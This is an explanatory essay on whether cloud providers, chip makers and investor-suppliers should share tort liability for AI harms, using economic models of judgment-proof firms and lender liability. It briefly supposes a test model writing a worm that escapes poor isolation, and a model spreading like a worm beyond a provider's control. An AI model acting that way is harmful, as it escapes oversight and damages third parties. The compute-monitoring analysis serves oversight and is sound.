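# Liability for Cloud Providers and Other Upstream Companies in AI, and Why Liability Falls Short on Catastrophic Risk

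## Who are the upstream actors in AI, and what is liability meant to do?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people or destroys property, the victims will usually seek compensation first from the company that built the system or the company that offered it to them. Both depend on upstream actors, which are companies that supply what an AI developer needs but do not build the model. These companies design the chips, own the data centres, rent out the computing power or provide the money. Some writers would make them share liability, above all for catastrophic harm (mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars or more), which a developer may be unable to pay for alone. Whether that would work depends on who the upstream companies are and what liability is meant to achieve.

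### The supply chain

The AI supply chain starts with chips. Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train advanced models, TSMC of Taiwan makes them, and TSMC buys its most important machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer on AI legislation, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95%, TSMC's share of advanced fabrication at about 90%, and ASML's share of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used in leading factories at 100%. These figures draw on works from 2021 and 2022, so they may have changed.

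Most AI developers rent their chips from a compute provider, a company that hires out the computing power used to train and run models. Most use machines run by Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which the industry calls hyperscalers because of their size. Firms outside the cloud business can also own data centres. For example, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists capacity in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 among the infrastructure commitments of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. xAI, which makes the competing Grok models, built both sites.

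Data suppliers such as Scale AI collect and label the data a model learns from. The model developer then trains the model. Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer puts the model to use in a product or service. HireVue, for example, sells employers software for screening job applicants. The users at the end of the chain may be large companies or individuals. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that users often see little of what happens upstream of them, which makes it harder for them to prove who caused an injury. The paper groups chip makers, data centres and clouds as "infrastructure providers", on whom nearly all AI deployments depend.

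These are all roles, and one company can fill several. Curl and Rozenshtein count Google as a cloud provider (Google Cloud), a data supplier (YouTube), a model developer (Google DeepMind) and a deployer (the Gemini app), and they also name it among the main designers of AI chips. Google is therefore an upstream actor when Anthropic runs Claude on its machines, and a developer when the model is Gemini. If Gemini caused a disaster, the victims could already sue one of the world's richest companies. The question of whether to hold upstream companies liable arises mainly when the developer is a separate, poorer firm. That is why it makes more sense to write rules for roles than for named kinds of company, as Curl and Rozenshtein recommend.

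### Suppliers as shareholders

Neither of these two maps includes investors, yet the biggest investors in the leading independent developers are often also their suppliers. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least about $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also sells through its suppliers, with purchases made through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds bringing in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

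Amazon and Google stand to gain or lose a great deal from Anthropic's conduct, but their shares carry no votes, so they have no formal say in it as shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share. Amazon and Google may still have other kinds of influence, because they supply Anthropic's computing and distribute its models on such a large scale.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has similar ties. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's October 2025 restructuring, according to the Chinese finance portal 金融界 in *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026). Its share is probably smaller now because OpenAI has since completed a large funding round. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports that Microsoft also earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue. In the funding round,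 which OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon invested $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank invested $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia have thus invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, since Nvidia, TSMC and several other chip companies also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the offer price.

### Compensation and deterrence

Tort is the part of civil law that matters most here. It lets people claim damages from someone who has wrongfully harmed them. One of its two main purposes is compensation, which moves the cost of an injury from the victim to whoever is responsible for it. The other is deterrence, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them.

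Liability is meant to deter accidents by making developers pay for the harm they cause, which economists call internalising the cost. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The test prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. A developer that never has to pay for accidents would save $1 million by skipping the test, but one that expects to pay in full has reason to run it, because it cuts the developer's expected accident costs by $5 million.

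Liability is meant to compensate victims and to prevent accidents, but a policy can do one without the other. A government fund could compensate every victim without making any company more careful, and a fine paid to the treasury could make companies more careful but leave victims with nothing. If a court orders a rich cloud provider to pay, the victims get their money, but accidents become rarer only if the provider can reduce the risk, either through its own precautions or through its terms with the developer.

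Liability is also only one of several ways to make companies careful. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) compare it with safety rules that a regulator sets in advance, and say they would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. They still see a use for tort, because courts can judge each case on its facts when technology outpaces the rule-writers, and because an industry finds it harder to capture many courts than one agency. When they wrote, the United States also had very little regulation of frontier developers for tort to supplement.

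### The basic legal rules

The rules below are those of the United States, where each state has its own tort law and the details differ.

**Negligence** is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this duty to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Courts consider expert opinion, safety statutes and customary industry practice when deciding what care was reasonable. For example, a developer would be negligent if it had its model write a computer worm as a test and the worm escaped because the developer had poorly isolated the test machine.

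**Strict liability** makes defendants liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Under strict liability, the developer in the last example would pay for the worm's damage even if the isolation had been as good as possible. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably add frontier AI to the list, but note that judges are reluctant to lengthen it.

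**Product liability** makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective goods. Its rules mix strict liability with negligence-like standards and vary by state. The maker of a driverless car might be liable if a flaw in the driving software steers the car into a cyclist. Software on its own is a harder case. In the few decisions available in 2024, courts most often held that software is not a "product" unless it comes inside a physical object. Plaintiffs have since challenged that position in suits against chatbot companies.

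**Causation** is the link a plaintiff must prove between the defendant's conduct and the injury. It can be very hard to show with AI. Someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of a model, for example, may never learn that a model was involved. Courts also tend to treat a criminal who misuses a model as an "intervening cause", which frees the earlier parties from liability if they could not have foreseen the misuse. Developers have publicly warned of many kinds of misuse, so it is difficult for them to call those kinds unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues also note that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. Each additional company between the defendant and the injury gives the defence another link to dispute, and a chip maker is several links away from the injury.

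**Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect all of the damages from any one liable party. If a court held a developer and its cloud provider jointly and severally liable for $10 billion, and the developer had only $1 billion, the victims could collect the other $9 billion from the cloud provider. The provider could then seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would recover little if the developer were bankrupt. Under the alternative, proportional liability, each party pays only its own share, so the victims would bear whatever the developer could not pay. Joint and several liability applies to the cloud provider only if the plaintiff first establishes that the provider is itself liable.

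### The least-cost avoider

When several companies could have prevented a harm, lawyers and economists often recommend placing liability on the one that could have done so most cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. For example, a developer might be able to build a filter into its model for $1 million, while a hundred deployers would each have to spend that much to build their own. Making the developer liable would then achieve the same safety for $1 million instead of $100 million.

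Real cases rarely come with such figures. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who follows plausible but false medical advice from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that carried the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it elsewhere. People disagree about which of these would have been cheapest or worked best, and this reflects a moral disagreement about who ought to have acted. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the medical law scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite the cheapest avoider when medical AI goes wrong.

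Curl and Rozenshtein still consider the principle a useful starting point. They suggest holding developers and deployers liable for unpredictable failures, such as a model inventing facts, and users liable for deliberate misuse. For output that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they suggest that joint and several liability along the whole chain may be right, because it gives every company a reason to prevent such output.

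Upstream actors only partly fit the principle. The further a company is from the final use, the less it knows about that use and the less precisely it can prevent misuse. A limit on chip sales, for example, constrains medical research as much as weapons work. On the other hand, courts and regulators can reach a few large suppliers much more easily than a crowd of anonymous or foreign users. Another argument for upstream liability is that the developer may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages it owes. This argument doesn't depend on the supplier being able to prevent harm at low cost, so it could apply to a cloud provider that is poorly placed to prevent harm but well able to pay damages. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

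### Three sizes of harm

How well liability works depends heavily on how large the harm is compared with the means of the company that caused it.

Some harm is small enough for the firm to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses a carelessly released model to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage. Anthropic, whose share offering raised $81.3 billion, could pay for that many times over. In such a case, liability can serve both its purposes if the victims can prove their case.

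If the harm exceeds what a firm can pay, the firm goes bankrupt. Victims then receive only part of what they are owed, and deterrence weakens because a company can lose no more than it has. The $1 million test discussed earlier, which lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, prevents $5 million of expected harm to the public. But if the developer is worth only $50 million, the test saves it just $500,000, so a developer that considers only its own money will not run it. One serious lawsuit may be enough to bankrupt a start-up. A frontier developer could pay much more, though its stock-market value is a poor guide to how much, since its shares would presumably collapse after a catastrophe. Judges may also hold a firm liable for less than it could pay, since some have refused to impose liability that they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate". Making richer upstream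 companies liable too raises the amount that victims can collect and gives someone a financial reason to prevent larger accidents.

Existential harm means human extinction, or a permanent collapse that leaves no working courts. Liability cannot compensate for it, because no plaintiff would remain to file a claim and no judge to hear it. The threat of damages also fails as a deterrent, whether the defendant is a start-up or Amazon, because everyone can see beforehand that nobody will ever collect them. If liability is to discourage risks of this size at all, companies must pay while the courts still exist, either for smaller accidents or for the risk itself.

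## Why make cloud providers and infrastructure owners pay?

A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The argument for upstream liability is that a richer supplier, if made to pay the rest, would demand more care from the developer. Economists have studied this argument since the 1980s, mostly with banks and polluting companies in mind, and have found conditions under which it fails.

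### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who owns $30,000 and might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person would also lose everything in a $30,000 accident, so they treat the two accidents alike.

People in this position take too little care and also take up dangerous activities they should leave alone. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. After building it, the company may also spend too little on safety. Safety regulation can force the company to run the plant more carefully, but it doesn't make the company pay for the danger that remains, so the company still has too strong a reason to build.

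Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets y are smaller than L will minimise x + p(x)y instead. Each dollar of care then saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends too little. If y is small enough, it spends nothing.

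Firms could in theory solve this by buying liability insurance, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell reviews several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Another is to extend liability to parties that have some relationship with the injurer, as the law does when it makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that those parties have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A cloud provider easily meets the first condition, but it is much less clear that it meets the second.

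### A $100 billion accident

Suppose a lab worth $10 billion is training a model that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $300 million precaution would lower the chance to 1%, preventing $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But the lab can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $100 million, and the lab will not spend $300 million on it.

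Now suppose the law makes the lab's cloud provider, which is worth $1 trillion, jointly and severally liable. After an accident, the victims would collect $10 billion from the lab and the other $90 billion from the provider.

| | Expected bill without the precaution | Expected bill with the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Provider | $1.8 billion | $900 million | $900 million |
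| Both together | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The provider saves $900 million if the lab takes the precaution, so it has good reason to insist that the lab do so. It could refuse to rent its machines to the lab otherwise, or even pay the whole $300 million itself and still save $600 million. If the accident happens anyway, victims receive all of their damages instead of a tenth.

Upstream liability can also stop projects that are not worth their risk. Suppose the lab expects to earn $1 billion from the model. If only the lab were liable, it would skip the precaution, set aside $200 million for expected liability and go ahead. But the project would cost society more than it earns. Even with the precaution, the total would be $1.3 billion, made up of $300 million in safety spending and $1 billion in expected harm. A liable provider would add its own $900 million of expected liability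 to the price of computing, so the lab would lose money on the project and drop it.

These figures assume strict liability. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care then owes nothing. Taking the precaution would save the lab its $200 million expected bill, which is still less than the precaution's $300 million cost. Under negligence, the lab would take the precaution only if it had more than $15 billion in assets, compared with more than $30 billion under strict liability. But negligence has this advantage only if a court would recognise that skipping the precaution was careless, which is hard to predict in a field with few settled safety practices.

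The example also assumes the provider can tell whether the lab has taken the precaution. Much of the economic debate is about what happens when the provider cannot tell.

### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Lawyers reached a similar idea from a different starting point. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Its examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop wrongdoing by withholding something the wrongdoer needs. For example, a company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to approve its accounts.

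Cloud providers look like good candidates for liability as gatekeepers, since most AI developers rent their computing power. But a provider has little power over a developer that can go elsewhere. Anthropic buys computing power from both Google and Amazon, so neither could stop a dangerous project on its own by refusing service. A liability rule would have to cover all the large providers, preferably including those abroad.

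If a lab can pay for the harm it causes, the judgment-proof argument gives no reason to make the cloud provider liable too, but the gatekeeper argument still does if the provider could have prevented the harm.

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) study products such as guns and cars, which manufacturers can design to be safer but whose use they cannot control. Hay and Spier find that buyers alone should be liable if they can pay for the harm they cause, because they will then be careful, look for safe products and buy only as many as are worth the risk.

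If buyers cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, the best strict liability rule in the basic model is "residual-manufacturer liability", where the buyer pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. Buyers will still be too careless, since they have little to lose. But the manufacturer has a reason to design a safer product, and the price rises to cover the expected harm, so people buy fewer dangerous products.

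Liability can therefore do some good even when a cloud provider cannot supervise its customer. A provider that knew nothing about a lab's safety testing could still protect its data centres better against model theft and charge more for risky work.

But a provider can charge more for risky work only if it knows which customers are risky. Hay and Spier give the example of a product that costs $10 to make. Harmless buyers make up 99% of the market and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If only buyers are liable and none of them can pay damages, the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. If the manufacturer is liable, it must charge $13 to cover the average harm of $3 per buyer. The harmless buyers then leave and the price rises to $310, which the harmful buyers are still willing to pay.

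A surcharge works better if dangerous customers are more sensitive to price than others, because they then leave first. That may not be true of AI, where a well-funded frontier lab can probably absorb a surcharge more easily than a university group doing medical research on the same machines. A provider could reduce the problem by applying the surcharge only to its largest AI customers, although size is a crude measure of danger.

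Hay and Spier also ask where the chain of responsibility should end. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a bomb made of fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. They leave open whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck rental firm should all have paid.

The $100 billion example suggests a partial answer for AI. Once a $1 trillion provider is liable for everything the lab cannot pay, making the chip maker liable too would only split the same damages among more companies. The extra litigation would be worthwhile only if the chip maker could prevent harm that the provider could not, or if the damages were more than the provider could pay.

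### How lender liability can cause more accidents

The best-known objection to extended liability comes from research on banks. In the United States, courts had begun to make some lenders pay to clean up land their borrowers had polluted. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modelled this policy and found that it can make accidents more frequent.

*Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) explains why making the lender liable leads the borrower to take less care in Pitchford's model. The lender cannot see how careful the borrower is, and the borrower's care depends on how much more it keeps if there is no accident than if there is one. A lender that may have to compensate victims will charge more for its loans. It can collect the extra money only when there has been no accident, because a serious accident bankrupts the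 borrower. The borrower therefore keeps less if there is no accident and still loses everything if there is one, so it has less reason to be careful.

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) gives the example of an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, a licence to run a cab. The medallion keeps its value and the business earns $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The entrepreneur can lower the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% through effort that costs the equivalent of $18.

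Suppose first that the lender has no liability and has first claim on the medallion. It is certain to get its $300 back, so it charges no interest in this simplified example. The entrepreneur has $200 to lose, so cutting the risk by ten percentage points is worth $20. That is more than the $18 cost of the effort, so the entrepreneur makes the effort.

Now suppose the lender must pay whatever the entrepreneur cannot. Even if it expects the entrepreneur to be careful, it has to ask for $389 to break even. The entrepreneur then has only $111 to lose, so the effort is worth about $11, less than it costs. A lender that foresaw this would have to ask for $500, which would leave the entrepreneur with nothing to lose.

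The same thing could happen to an AI lab. In the $100 billion example, the lab skipped the $300 million precaution even when the provider wasn't liable, so upstream liability couldn't make it less careful. But suppose the precaution costs $95 million. Without upstream liability, the lab would take it, because it saves the lab $100 million in expected losses. If the provider becomes liable and cannot check what the lab is doing, it must recover at least $900 million of expected liability through its prices. The lab then has about $9.1 billion to lose, so the precaution saves it only $91 million, and the lab skips the precaution. Making the provider liable therefore raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2% and increases expected harm by $1 billion.

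Pitchford concluded that partial lender liability works better than either full liability or none. In his model, a lender that is liable for less of the harm charges the borrower less, so the borrower has more to lose if it causes harm. Each victim receives less money than under full liability, but fewer people may be harmed.

### Information and bargaining power

Pitchford's result depends on the assumptions that the lender cannot observe the borrower's care and that it competes so hard for business that it passes on all its costs. Other economists have changed these assumptions and reached different conclusions.

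*Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1997) models how the effect of liability depends on what the bank can see. If the bank can see everything the firm does, full liability leads to the right amount of lending and care, because the bank makes safety a condition of the loan, as the provider did in the $100 billion example. If the bank cannot see the firm's profits, full liability makes it lend too little. If it can see the profits but not the safety effort, full liability blocks too many worthwhile projects and still too often leaves the firm taking too little care.

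Partial liability usually does better in these cases, but for some projects the liability needed to make the bank encourage care is so high that the bank would refuse to lend. Boyer and Laffont suggest pairing partial liability with a subsidy to the lender. They also criticise Pitchford for taking the borrower's wealth as given, since a lender might look for a richer borrower. A liable cloud provider could similarly require a lab to hold more capital before renting it a large cluster of chips.

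*How liable should a lender be?* (Balkenborg, 2001) changed the assumption about competition and found that extended liability becomes useful again if the lender has most of the bargaining power. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) shows how this can happen. A powerful lender wants to keep as much profit as it can, so it is reluctant to leave the borrower the reward that would make care worthwhile. Having to pay for accidents gives the lender a reason to leave that reward in place. If the borrower has most of the bargaining power instead, making the lender liable may achieve nothing.

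Pitchford (2001) accepted much of this in a reply to his critics. He agreed that rich creditors with strong bargaining power weaken the perverse effect, but noted that it can persist when the firm has more actions to choose from. He also suggested that contracts may matter less than other remedies, such as monitoring loan approvals and mergers.

Cloud providers have some bargaining power over frontier labs because few companies can supply computing on the scale the labs need. Anthropic, for example, is committed to large purchases from Google and Amazon for years. But the labs have leverage too, since a provider like Microsoft would not want to lose the revenue it earns from OpenAI. A small start-up renting the same machines has much less influence over its terms, so Balkenborg's result may apply better to start-ups than to frontier labs.

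Tirole (2009), in *From Pigou to Extended Liability*, notes that the government could tax a borrower directly and put the money in a fund for victims. Making the lender liable improves on this only if the lender knows more about the borrower than the government does and uses what it knows. He also warns that a guarantor may itself run out of money, so that one firm's failure damages healthy businesses elsewhere. The collapse of a large cloud provider would hurt even customers that have nothing to do with AI.

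Liability can also change which companies do business with each other. Boyer and Laffont describe earlier work by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman on manufacturers and retailers. Rich companies that might have to pay for their partners' accidents prefer to deal with other rich companies, which leaves poor companies to deal with one another. In AI, the riskiest labs might move to small compute providers with few assets, and again nobody would be able to pay victims.

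Boyd and Ingberman find that this sorting does not happen if economies of scale are large enough, because splitting up production would cost too much. In that case, joint and several liability does better than making only the producer liable. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centres, so the largest labs would find it hard to leave the hyperscalers, but companies that run smaller models could move much more easily.

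Together, these models support upstream liability most strongly where the provider can check the precautions it is paying for, has the power to demand them, and cannot easily lose the customer to a poorer rival. They give much less support to a rule that makes a provider pay in full for harm caused by customers it cannot monitor.

### Who wants cloud companies to share liability for AI?

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. She says companies that host and deploy models may also deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. This is narrower than the rule in the $100 billion example. Under her approach, a host might have to pay if it had ignored signs of misuse, but presumably not if it had done nothing wrong,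 however rich it was.

The same article raises a case that is harder to settle. A business builds an AI agent on an open model, which anyone can download and run. The business runs the agent in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The original developer may have no say in how the business uses the model, and the business may be unable to pay, which leaves the cloud company as the remaining party to hold liable.

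*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay from July 2026, proposes that whoever deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Google would be liable for what the Chinese open model Kimi does if Google runs it on its own hardware. If Anthropic runs Claude on Google's hardware, Anthropic would be liable. A private individual who runs a DeepSeek model in a rented cloud would likewise be liable for what it does.

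Google would therefore pay for harm caused by Kimi because it is the deployer, whether or not it owned the machines. According to the essay, liability works best when it falls entirely on the one party most able to prevent the harm. This reasoning is close to the least-cost avoider principle, and it does not justify making a provider pay because its customer is poor.

One reader of the essay at first thought it would make hardware owners liable, and objected that this would force cloud companies to spy on their customers. That objection does apply to broader forms of upstream liability. According to the economic models, a liable provider that doesn't monitor its customers may make accidents more likely, so the policy's benefits depend on the surveillance the reader objected to.

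Another reader pointed out that an individual could get around the essay's rule by setting up a limited liability company just to run the model. The essay's proposal covers both criminal and civil liability, and the reader was worried mainly about the criminal side. But the same arrangement would also keep victims from collecting damages, because the deployer would be a company with no assets. A cloud provider might even encourage such arrangements, since renting out bare machines would free it from the liability it would have if it ran the model itself.

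Some writers accept that developers may be unable to pay and still reject upstream liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making frontier developers exclusively liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, and requiring them to carry insurance. He argues that developers are the least-cost avoiders, especially as models become more autonomous and users have less control. A single defendant would also reduce litigation and keep premiums down. Under his plan, the insurer replaces the cloud provider in the $100 billion example as the solvent company with a reason to demand care.

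### Are frontier developers really too poor to pay?

The $10 billion lab in the example is small by current standards. Google, which develops its own models, can pay for far more harm than an independent start-up, and so can Meta. The offer price of Anthropic's shares valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, more than the provider in the example is worth.

If a $100 billion judgment would cost Anthropic's shareholders the full amount, the $300 million precaution is worth $1 billion to them, and they should want the company to take it. If the accident would destroy the company, the precaution is worth about $11 billion to them. Amazon and Google, as large shareholders, already stand to lose more than $300 billion combined if that happens, whether or not a court makes them liable as suppliers. For accidents of this size, upstream liability may add little to the incentives that frontier developers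 and their main suppliers already have.

Victims are in a worse position than those figures suggest, because the shares would probably collapse after a disaster. The prospect of that loss would still give shareholders a reason to be careful beforehand, but victims could not collect the lost value. They might also have to compete with other creditors. If Anthropic went bankrupt, Google and Amazon could probably claim part of what was left, because it has committed to buying services from them. A rule that made Google and Amazon pay victims would at least stop them from keeping money that the victims needed.

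Rich companies can also arrange to be judgment-proof. Che and Spier describe how New York taxi owners put their cabs into many small companies, each owning two or three medallions, and borrowed heavily against the medallions. Accident victims who won in court could often collect little. In one well-known case, the owner had split the cabs among separate corporations, and the court ruled that the corporations' lack of money was not enough reason to hold the owner liable.

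Large companies have used similar methods. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine decided to give up ownership of its oil before shipping it to American refineries. Che and Spier also cite a study that attributed a 20% increase in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large firms outsourcing risky work. Other research found that the oil industry responded to greater liability by bringing more of its work in-house, so the evidence is mixed. Still, a rich technology company could place its most dangerous AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. Victims would then need a way to hold the parent company liable, which would itself be a form of extended liability.

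Wealth also does little to make a developer careful if the developer underestimates the risk. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they move faster than their cautious rivals. His later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), treats judgment-proofness as one of several pressures on frontier companies, alongside the race for market share and the overconfidence of their founders. A developer that thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million will skip the $300 million precaution even if it has $1 trillion to lose. Making a cloud provider liable would help only if the provider judged the risk more accurately, and a provider that has invested billions in the developer may well share its optimism.

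The judgment-proof argument is therefore weaker for today's richest frontier developers than the $100 billion example suggests, unless the harm runs into the trillions. It is much stronger for the smaller companies that build on their work or on open models. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can rent machines, download a capable model and give it access to other companies' systems. If the model then causes $1 billion of damage, the start-up can pay its victims half a cent for every dollar they lost. The cloud provider may be the only other company the victims can find, and the only one that could have refused the start-up's business.

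## Could a cloud provider or chip maker prevent an AI disaster?

Whether upstream liability could help prevent accidents, and how much, depends on what suppliers can see and do. A compute provider can see how much computing each customer uses, and it can cut a customer off at once. It normally can't see what a model is for, how dangerous it is or whether the developer has tested it. A chip maker sees even less, and loses most of its control when it sells the chip.

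### What the bill reveals

Cloud companies charge by use, so they keep detailed records of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers know about their customers.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
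| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Almost never |
| Electricity use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but their work probably becomes less efficient |
| How hard each chip is working | Some do | Yes, but their work probably becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Already hidden from the provider |

A cloud provider can use its billing records to roughly estimate how much computing went into a model. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time the customer had them, and the share of top speed they probably reached. Suppose a developer rents 40,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The chips would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at top speed, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> if they averaged 35% of it. President Biden's 2023 executive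 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the developer would have had to report this one.

The estimate is an upper limit for any one model, because the developer may have trained several smaller models or used some of the chips to answer users' questions. Other records help tell these uses apart. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchange data with one another in regular patterns but send little elsewhere.

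Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite programs that identified AI jobs across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Real customers' jobs would be more varied, and some customers might disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if every false alarm meant reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

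### What stays hidden

The amount of computing is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A provider's records don't show what data the model learned from, whether it can help design a pathogen, or whether anyone tested it for that. In the earlier $100 billion example, they would not show whether the lab had taken the $300 million precaution.

Cloud providers generally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they must do so to keep their systems running or comply with the law. Heim and colleagues describe a technique called confidential computing that could let providers verify some facts about a customer's work without seeing the code or data. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner, and can certify chosen facts about what ran there. A lab might use this to prove that it had run a particular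 safety test without revealing its model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

A provider could also refuse to rent out a large cluster until the lab shows it an independent safety audit, much as a bank asks for accounts before it makes a loan. The provider would get some of the information it needs without spying on the lab, although it would have to trust the auditor.

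Audits and close monitoring make sense only for large customers. Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to frontier AI, which lets providers ignore the vast majority of jobs. This is a problem for upstream liability because the customers least able to pay for a disaster are mostly small. A start-up with $5 million that downloads a capable model doesn't have to train one, so its cloud bill may look like any other software company's. Providers can monitor a frontier lab much more closely, but a frontier lab is also better able to pay its own damages.

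### What a provider can do

The most developed proposal, made by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in 2023, is a "know your customer" scheme for anyone renting enough computing to train a frontier model, based on the identity checks that banks make. So few customers buy on this scale that a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, including who ultimately owns it. Such checks could expose a front company for a terrorist group or a hostile army, but they would do little about a well-known developer that is careless.

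Heim and colleagues note that records of who used which machines could also help investigators after an accident to trace a harmful system to its developer and decide who is liable. A provider could therefore help victims win damages even if it paid none itself.

Cloud providers can write safety conditions into their contracts and stop serving customers who break them. They can also slow a customer's work or reduce the number of chips it can use while they investigate. Curl and Rozenshtein compare cutting off a cloud customer to freezing a bank account, because both take effect immediately.

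But a provider has to know when to act. If a model begins spreading like a computer worm, the provider may learn of it only from the police or the victims. It can then close the customer's account, but it can't disable one model without looking at the customer's code or data. Closing the account wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere.

Providers have more direct control over security. They guard the buildings, maintain the machines and protect the network, while customers are responsible for their own software and staff. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not the best government hackers. If someone stole a dangerous model because the provider had protected its network poorly, the provider might well be the least-cost avoider. Liability for such failures would give providers a reason to prevent them.

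A provider may also be unwilling to use its powers. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting, because both profit from rapid progress. Amazon and Google, for example, would be overseeing Anthropic, a company they partly own. Liability would give them a reason to be stricter, but they would still lose money by stopping Anthropic's work.

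### Why chip makers have less control

Chips have several features that make them attractive to regulators. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a chip can do only so much work, so capacity taken by one user is unavailable to others, and that its speed is easy to measure. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they need so much power, and very few companies make the chips.

These features help a government decide who gets chips, but they don't help Nvidia supervise how the chips are used after they're sold. Nvidia may sell to a cloud company that rents the chips to a lab, which sells thousands of businesses access to its models. Nvidia can't track each chip's use or turn a chip off remotely. Even if it refuses to sell to a company again, that company keeps the chips it already has.

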